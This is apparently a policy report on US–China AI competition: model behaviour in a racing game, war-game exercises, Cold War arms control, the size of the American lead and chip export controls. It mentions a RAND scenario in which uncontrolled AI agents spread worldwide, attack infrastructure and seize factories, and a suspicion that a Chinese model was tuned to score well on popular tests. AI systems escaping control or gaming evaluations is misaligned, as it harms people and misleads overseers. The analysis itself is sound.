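GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but most of the difference between people and models doesn't show up in the averages. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while nearly all of Claude Opus 5's and Claude Sonnet 5's games fell into two. People and Claude Sonnet 5 responded mostly to the opponent's last move, but GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the companies, and two of the Gemini models' choices depended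 most on the level of risk.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Given the earnings above, that is a sensible policy for a player who expects the opponent to do the same, and a better one than people managed, so less variety does not necessarily mean worse judgement. Han's model of teams that copy success predicts 99% Unsafe choices at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%, and Claude's choices were closer to these predictions than people's were. People hardly reacted to the difference between 60% and 90%, which is a reason to distrust the exact thresholds that models like Han's produce.

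These results matter if officials ask language models for advice on a rivalry, such as whether to answer a Chinese AI project with an American one. An official who consulted GPT-5-nano might get an argument for restraint, while a colleague who consulted a Gemini model might get one for speed, and neither would know how much the answer depended on the choice of model. Asking the same model twenty times would not help much, because the near-identical answers would look like a consensus. Twenty human advisers would probably disagree, and the official could then see that the question was hard.

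More worryingly, one sentence about the executive's appetite for risk changed the models' rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas among people, appetite for risk had almost no relation to how often they chose Unsafe. A model told that it works for a bold leader may therefore recommend bold action, and the leader may take this as confirmation from a neutral source.

Models can also recite rules that they cannot apply. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with 685 questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly 17% of the time. Newer and larger models may well do better. The study does not measure the quality of models' advice to governments, because playing a company in a game is a different task,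 but it is a good reason to test models before officials rely on them.

### Officials and experts in invented crises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI", in which 10 to 16 people play the US president's senior national security advisers. By late 2025 it had held 52 of them across nine scenarios, according to RAND's Rich Girven, who describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

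The scenario closest to an AI arms race is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have AGI already and asks the government for support (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

The players disagreed about how to respond. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action than the others did, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

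This is useful evidence on how belief in a race might speed up development. The players all received the same news about China, but their recommendations varied with what they thought AGI was and what it would do for its owner. This fits the idea that whether racing makes sense depends on the value of coming second. But the players already held these beliefs, so their other opinions may explain both the beliefs and the recommendations. For example, someone who is hawkish about China may find it easier to believe that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage.

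*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, which begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

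In the four runs, held in 2025, the response players wanted depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they saw it as an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including steps to forestall Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. A wrong guess about who was responsible in the first few days could prevent cooperation when both countries needed it, which is a reason to set up an incident channel before a crisis begins.

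But RAND's players were only recommending cooperation to an imaginary president, and there was no Chinese player to refuse, demand something in return or suspect a trick. The organisers also influenced the results through the story. In Robot Insurgency, the players learned for certain that a rogue AI was responsible, though in a real crisis each government might suspect the other of inventing that explanation. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasised loss of control and made small changes to the scenario and the suggested responses between runs. The funders included philanthropies concerned about AI risk, although RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

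The mix of players varied too. Of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. One run had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Comparing these two runs would be an easy first step toward finding out whether analysts can stand in for officials, though two runs are far too few to settle it.

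In the role-playing workshop Intelligence Rising, players act as elected officials and their AI advisers in different major states, or as executives at leading technology companies, according to *Intelligence Rising* by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. It concludes that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risks.

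Forty-three games is a lot for this field, but the conclusions are hard to separate from the game's design. CSER describes the workshop as a way for decision-makers to experience the tensions and risks of competitive AI development. If the rules make racing dangerous, players will learn that it is. How players responded to the danger is more informative than the fact that they faced it. But organisers' impressions of those responses are a poor substitute for a count, since people remember spectacular collapses more readily than uneventful successes.

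In a newer exercise, an AI agent played China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the exercise on 21 July 2026. Members of two House of Representatives committees, from both parties, played the American government in a cyber crisis set in 2027. The agent's makers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Defense One (2026) reports that players in what appears to be the same exercise had to decide whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

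One advantage of an AI opponent over a human is that the organisers can run it hundreds of times against different American choices. But Pham and colleagues' results suggest that its behaviour could depend heavily on how its makers described its role. An agent that has learned from a list of cyberattacks may also be a poor guide to when China compromises. If lawmakers came away thinking that Beijing never backs down, that impression might reflect the list rather than how China behaves.

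### What it would take to apply these results to governments

The race experiment would need a group of players with no rival to measure the effect of competition. Fernández Domingos and Han would also have to predict the copying and falling-behind effects, then find them again with new players. Those players should include officials, ideally from both countries, deciding in committees as governments do. If Chinese and American officials behaved much like volunteers on Prolific, it would matter less that the original players were volunteers.

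Later versions of the game would also need to make the danger shared, since a reckless winner in the current one ruins only itself. If a rival's setback could cost players their own earnings, they might be more careful, or they might decide that their own caution was pointless. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns to later versions. These additions would be the most useful for diplomats, because researchers could compare how much each reduced Unsafe choices.

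Crisis exercises need a different remedy. An organiser could run the same crisis many times and change one detail at random. In Two Moonshots, for instance, half the groups might read an intelligence report saying that AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage, and the other half a report saying that rivals would catch up within a year. If the first half chose to race much more often, the organiser would know that the belief had caused the difference. The exercise would also need people to play China, preferably people who have worked with its government, and they would have to be free to refuse an American offer.

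The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, has proposed an exercise about blocking a Chinese AGI project. The exercise described in CNAS (2026) would explore at what point and how the United States might intervene. If a human team played China, it could also show whether the threat of intervention made that team slow down or hurry. Even a good exercise would leave some doubt, because players know that nobody will die. Researchers can reduce that doubt only by checking the results against real decisions, such as whether AI companies loosen their safety rules after a competitor does.

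## How earlier arms races were slowed

Unlike the players in a crisis exercise, American and Soviet leaders in the Cold War had real weapons. They agreed on some limits and failed to agree on others. They also secretly broke one agreement and raced hard against threats that turned out not to exist.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts had written that spring. They proposed an international authority that would own all uranium mining and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

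Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that the financier Bernard Baruch made the plan harsher when he presented it to a United Nations commission. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no Security Council veto, and Soviet resources surveyed before the United States gave up anything. Five days after his presentation, the Soviet Union proposed destroying all atomic bombs, which only the United States had, within three months of a treaty taking effect.

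The commission backed Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, and it did not slow the arms race. The number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first, and to more than 10,000 by 1959.

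The Baruch Plan failed mainly because neither government wanted to do without the bomb. American planners needed it to defend Europe with a much smaller army, and many expected their monopoly to last for years. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, according to Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, but probably to answer American criticism. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

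Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, because any order of steps gave one side an advantage. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its research and its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to give that up first. Stalin would also have seen inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a mortal threat. China could likewise object to an AI agreement that began with a count of its chips.

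### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, after the first spy satellites sent back photographs, the estimate had fallen to 10 to 25 launchers. Historians usually put the real number at four, and the United States already had dozens.

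The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, and Soviet secrecy made the boasts hard to check. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates of the Soviet missile force than the Army and Navy did. A presidential candidate attacking the party in power also had little reason to prefer the lower estimates.

Photographs, rather than an agreement, ended the fear of a missile gap, but they did not stop the build-up. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that year that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By then the Soviet Union was building quickly too, and around 1970 it overtook the United States in land-based missiles. Fear of a Soviet lead that did not exist had helped to cause an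 arms race, and Rendall and colleagues worry that the same could happen with China.

### The hotline and the treaties, 1963–1991

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct line for typed messages. Kennedy (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. The agreement did not limit weapons. The United States used the line during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to keep the Soviet Union from misreading US fleet movements, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021). The two governments used it again in the war of 1973 and agreed three times to modernise it. Nobody can say whether it prevented a war, but it cost little and both sides could benefit from it without trusting each other. The AI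 incident channel announced in September 2026 is more like the hotline than a treaty.

A ban on nuclear tests was harder to agree on. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, and by then the main dispute over a ban was about inspections. Khrushchev would accept two or three at most and the United States wanted more, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections. They then reached agreement in 12 days, on 25 July 1963, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But the United States and the Soviet Union both carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

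Later treaties limited the weapons themselves. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) came at the end of the Cold War.

| Agreement | Main limit | How each side checked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | No tests in the air, in space or under water | Its own detectors, from a distance | Fallout fell, and testing moved underground |
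| SALT I, 1972 | 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet land-based launchers | Satellites | Both sides put more warheads on each missile |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, later one, with 100 interceptors per site | Satellites | The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 |
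| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Inspectors and satellites | Both sides met the limits in 2001 |

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concedes in *Cold War to Code War* that the SALT treaties did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals. That understates the shortcomings of SALT I, which capped launchers but not warheads, so the competition moved to warheads. Large cuts came only after Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations and lower military spending, accepted inspectors on Soviet soil.

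Historians usually attribute the agreements of the 1960s and 1970s to mutual vulnerability. Once each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, extra missiles gained it little. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who use this to explain why the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. By 1968, they argue, both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

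The Cuban missile crisis also helped. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that it left Kennedy more devoted to arms control than any president he had known, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The crisis gave both governments a reason to finish work they had already begun. They had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and both had included a rapid communications link in draft treaties in early 1962, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* notes. But the crisis also gave Soviet leaders a reason to build more missiles, and Hiroshima, a far greater shock, had led to no agreement. The Cuban crisis could have killed hundreds of millions of people, so it is dangerous to rely on a comparable AI disaster to bring governments together.

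Some arms-control ideas came from scientists. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the Pugwash conferences became a regular unofficial dialogue. At the 1962 conference, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to police a nuclear test ban. Khrushchev took up the idea, but the eventual treaty did not include it. American scientists also spent years telling Soviet colleagues that missile defences would only make each side build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected that argument when McNamara made it in 1967, but five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty. Pugwash probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to tell how much, because missile defences were also expensive and easy to overwhelm, which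 gave both sides other reasons to limit them.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought the weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear bombs, which made a ban easy to agree on. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it provided no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

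The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

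Part of the explanation is that cheating was easy to hide, because a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Soviet biologists also gained money and new laboratories from the programme. But many of those involved believed the Americans were cheating as well. Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's senior scientists, later said he had believed this until he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. Inspections might therefore have both caught cheats and weakened one of the reasons for cheating.

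Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose the commercial secrets of its drug companies. AI companies could make the same two arguments against inspections of their own work.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The dispute over whether AI competition is an arms race is partly about terminology. Hatz examined 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, though many see a possible arms race in its military uses.

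Other objections are more substantial. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States and China have not yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese developers to follow closely if an American company builds superintelligence, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb. Roggeveen adds that getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but coming second mattered much less in the Cold War. On this view, the right comparison for AI depends on how desperate the US–China rivalry is.

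Zaidi and Dafoe use the comparison mainly because the 1940s were a rare time when powerful people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on a new technology. They also list many differences, most of which make agreement on AI harder.

Software is easier to steal and spread than a bomb. A thief who copies a trained model can run it on any suitable computers, and Hatz notes that releasing a model has no direct nuclear parallel. Even so, Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project leaked nuclear secrets. Private companies also lead AI development, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes, so a president who signed an AI treaty would still have to make the companies obey it. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds that international bodies are poorly suited to dealing with companies directly, and that there is no political will to create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency,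 which inspects nuclear material.

AI is more like biology than missiles because the same technology has both civilian and military uses. Medium-range missiles have no peaceful use, so the INF Treaty's ban was simple to define. But an AI model that repairs software can also help someone attack it. AI capability is also hard to count. SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, and both sides put more warheads on each missile. An agreement that capped chips might similarly push developers to get more out of each chip.

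A country that can already retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. This difference may be the biggest obstacle to limiting AI. If there is no such point, rivals may never reach the mutual vulnerability that made nuclear limits acceptable.

An AI race should be easier to slow than the nuclear race in one respect, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, while uranium turned up in more places than the United States could control. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that today's great powers knew more about each other than the wartime allies did, and that their interests were less directly opposed, though they wrote this before the chip restrictions of 2022.

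Fear of losing control of AI could do the most to slow the AI race, since it gives each country its own reason for caution. The nearest nuclear precedent is fallout, which harmed the citizens of the country doing the testing. Public anger over fallout helped bring about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Scientists could measure fallout in milk and children's teeth, but nobody can yet measure the chance of losing control of a superintelligence.

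The United States and China also have less time than the Cold War superpowers did. After the Baruch Plan failed, the superpowers took 17 years to agree on a hotline, 26 to limit missile launchers and 41 to abolish a class of missiles. If AGI is only a few years away, the two countries today need to learn faster.

### What four cases can establish

The INF Treaty shows that bitter rivals can accept inspectors and destroy weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention shows that a government can sign a ban while planning to break it. But four cases are too few to estimate how likely the United States and China are to do either. All four also involve the same two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, and other cases would leave a different impression. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914 and ended up at war, while the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the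 battleships of five powers for more than a decade.

The cases are also poor evidence about causes. Nobody can check how 1963 would have gone without the Cuban crisis, or the 1960s without Pugwash. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early nuclear years as close to a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the result. They therefore recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions, rather than relying on the outcome. By that standard, the missile gap may be the most useful of the four cases for Americans now, because the officials who misjudged the Soviet lead, like anyone estimating China's progress in AI, had a secretive rival and colleagues who stood to gain from a high estimate.

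Hatz is right that even a failed comparison can teach something, such as why nuclear-style inspections would not work on software, but that lesson comes mostly from knowing about software. History is more useful for understanding what has changed less, such as how leaders respond to fear, secrecy and the suspicion that the other side is cheating.

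## The size of the American lead and the effect of chip controls

Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, so China's progress in AI is easier to estimate than the number of Soviet missiles was for American officials in the 1950s. American developers have led since at least 2023, and most careful tests put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind. It is much less clear whether chip controls are responsible for this lead, or whether the lead makes AI safer.

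### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single index. Every model to top the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the Beijing company's model with older American ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both Chinese models on cyberattacks and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026.

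| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed.

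The American lead may have widened since. American models improved sharply at cyberattacks in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 had only matched models from before that jump. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model that Moonshot AI released in July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never got its own code to run on the target, but the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

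Kimi K3 looked much closer to the American models on general tests. It ranked third in July on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis but had fallen to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In *Import AI 465* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the model as somewhat brittle and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to do well on popular tests. Clark works for a competitor. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls such subtle tuning standard across the industry, so it may raise American models' scores too. By November the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index scored 47 and the best American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of that difference comes from a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates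 the score.

The percentage gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on how hard the test is, and some widely quoted figures make it look tiny. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% on the LiveBench test, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of school mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, but on an unpublished programming test the scores were 42% and 80%. An average over mostly easy tests would therefore make a model half a year behind look nearly equal.

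### How a score gap becomes a number of months

The simplest way to measure the Chinese lag is to find an older American model with the same score as a Chinese one and count the months between the two releases. Scores seldom match exactly, so the analyst has to choose a slightly weaker or stronger American model, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The weaker one makes the lag look a little too long, and the stronger one makes it look too short. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth line through the scores of the leading models.

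DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025 and scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 in March and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so DeepSeek was between seven and a half and eight months behind. The trend in the best scores gives a similar estimate. Epoch found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. DeepSeek was 9.4 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest American model at the time, which is about eight months of progress at that rate.

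The methods do not always agree so well. According to Epoch AI, since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, and 8 points behind. At an improvement rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The estimates probably differ because the leading models improve in jumps, so a new model can match one from four months ago and still be far below the latest.

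A single model's lag is also uncertain. Epoch's margin of error for DeepSeek-V3.2's score runs from 141.0 to 147.2, a spread equal to more than five months of progress at 14 points a year. A change from eight months to six between one Chinese model and the next could be noise. The seven-month average since 2023 is more reliable because it covers many models.

CAISI assumes that a model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + *e*^(δ − θ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving the same task. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93%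 of the time.

The choice of tests affects the result more than the formula does. On the tests DeepSeek itself reported, its model looked only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on, which is a good reason to prefer its figure. But CAISI is not neutral. In a press release about an earlier CAISI evaluation, issued by its parent agency NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". Epoch and AISI have less reason to favour American companies and found gaps of similar size, so any bias is probably small.

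All these measurements cover released models. If American companies hold back their best models longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is larger.

### Why "open against closed" is not "China against America"

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and remove its safeguards, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers. AISI found that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, and people often quote that figure as China's distance behind the United States. The two gaps are similar for now because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

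The gap between open and closed models could become a poor measure of the American lead. Alibaba has kept some of its models closed, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 4, while OpenAI has released an open one, gpt-oss-120b. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best work, the gap would grow even if China were catching up. It would also shrink without any Chinese progress if an American company released the best open model.

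The two gaps also matter to different people. The open–closed gap matters to someone defending a hospital's computers, because it shows how soon criminals anywhere will be able to download today's best hacking tools. A government worried about China needs to know what Chinese developers can build, including what they do not publish.

Neither gap shows whether the two countries are racing. China would trail by a steady seven months if it were racing as hard as it could with too few chips, but it might also do so if its companies were content to copy, at a fraction of the cost, whatever had worked in America.

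### Chips, computing power and money

The United States is much further ahead in computing power than in model quality. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, about 16 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. Its largest estimate for an American model, xAI's Grok 4, is about 33 times its largest for a Chinese model, Qwen3-Max. Epoch calls the estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for the gaps to disappear.

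The newest chips suggest that the difference will last. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200:

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second, low precision | 2 quadrillion | 35 to 50 quadrillion |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Data moved to and from memory per second | 4 TB | 19 to 22 TB |

Huawei would need at least 17 of its chips to match the raw speed of one Nvidia chip, and more in practice, because chips lose time passing data to each other.

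The United States also leads China in private AI investment, with $285.9 billion in Stanford's 2026 index, according to Caixin Global. This measure excludes Chinese state funding, so it understates what China spends. But Chinese AI companies are small by American standards. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI, although investors valued the company at $65 billion by July 2026. Qian writes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

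Chinese companies have stayed about seven months behind American companies with a small fraction of the computing power. A follower needs less because it knows which methods work and can skip the failed experiments. A large cut in China's chip supply may therefore add only a little to the American lead.

### The chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The US government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China on 7 October 2022. It widened the rules a year later to cover weaker chips and more kinds of equipment, and required licences for exports to 43 countries in order to stop resale to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

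Chinese companies found they could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not make clear whether this included renting out the chips' computing power (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, The National Law Review, 2026). Data centres multiplied in South-East Asia. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia alone was adding about three gigawatts of capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024. He thought ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies would use a lot of it.

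In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers with different access to American chips. The Trump administration never enforced it, and then loosened some of the existing controls. It let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, a few months after blocking those sales. In November 2025, after trade talks, the Commerce Department suspended for one year its Affiliates Rule, which had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

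In December 2025 Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 does about 2,000 trillion eight-bit calculations per second, twice the figure Tom's Hardware gives for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Licensed shipments could therefore give Chinese developers better chips than Huawei, China's leading chip designer, was about to offer. The benefit depends on deliveries, which need approval in Washington and willing buyers in China, where officials have pressed companies to use domestic chips.

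On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again, this time to limit renting. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H200 has about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H200s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

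Running at 40% of that speed, 750 such chips would take about ten weeks to do as many calculations as Epoch estimates for DeepSeek-V3.1, and about three and a half years to match its estimate for GPT-5. So the limit allows useful models but not large ones. It applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres, which would help it serve customers but not train one very large model.

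The rule also requires a licence when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, and gives data centres already above the limit 90 days to obtain one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well.

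The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about it. The department now says renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although it had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules.

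### Whether a larger lead would make AI safer

The safety argument for chip controls is that they would leave Chinese developers with less computing power, so their models would fall further behind. American developers would then have more time to take precautions, and would use it to do so.

There is good evidence that controls reduce China's computing power. In November 2026 Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed its releases because it could get fewer advanced chips, and Bloomberg found unused capacity in Asian data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Unused capacity near China suggests that the customers who left had no equally good alternative. But both reports came within weeks of the controls being tightened, and companies also delay models for other reasons.

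It is harder to show that chip controls have lengthened the lead. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it cannot show how large the gap would have been without them. A stable gap does not prove that the controls failed either, because China might have caught up without them. Estimates of the present lead are consistent with the controls having worked or failed. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, estimated the lead at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), while Tom's Hardware expects a lead of up to nine months if the new restrictions hold.

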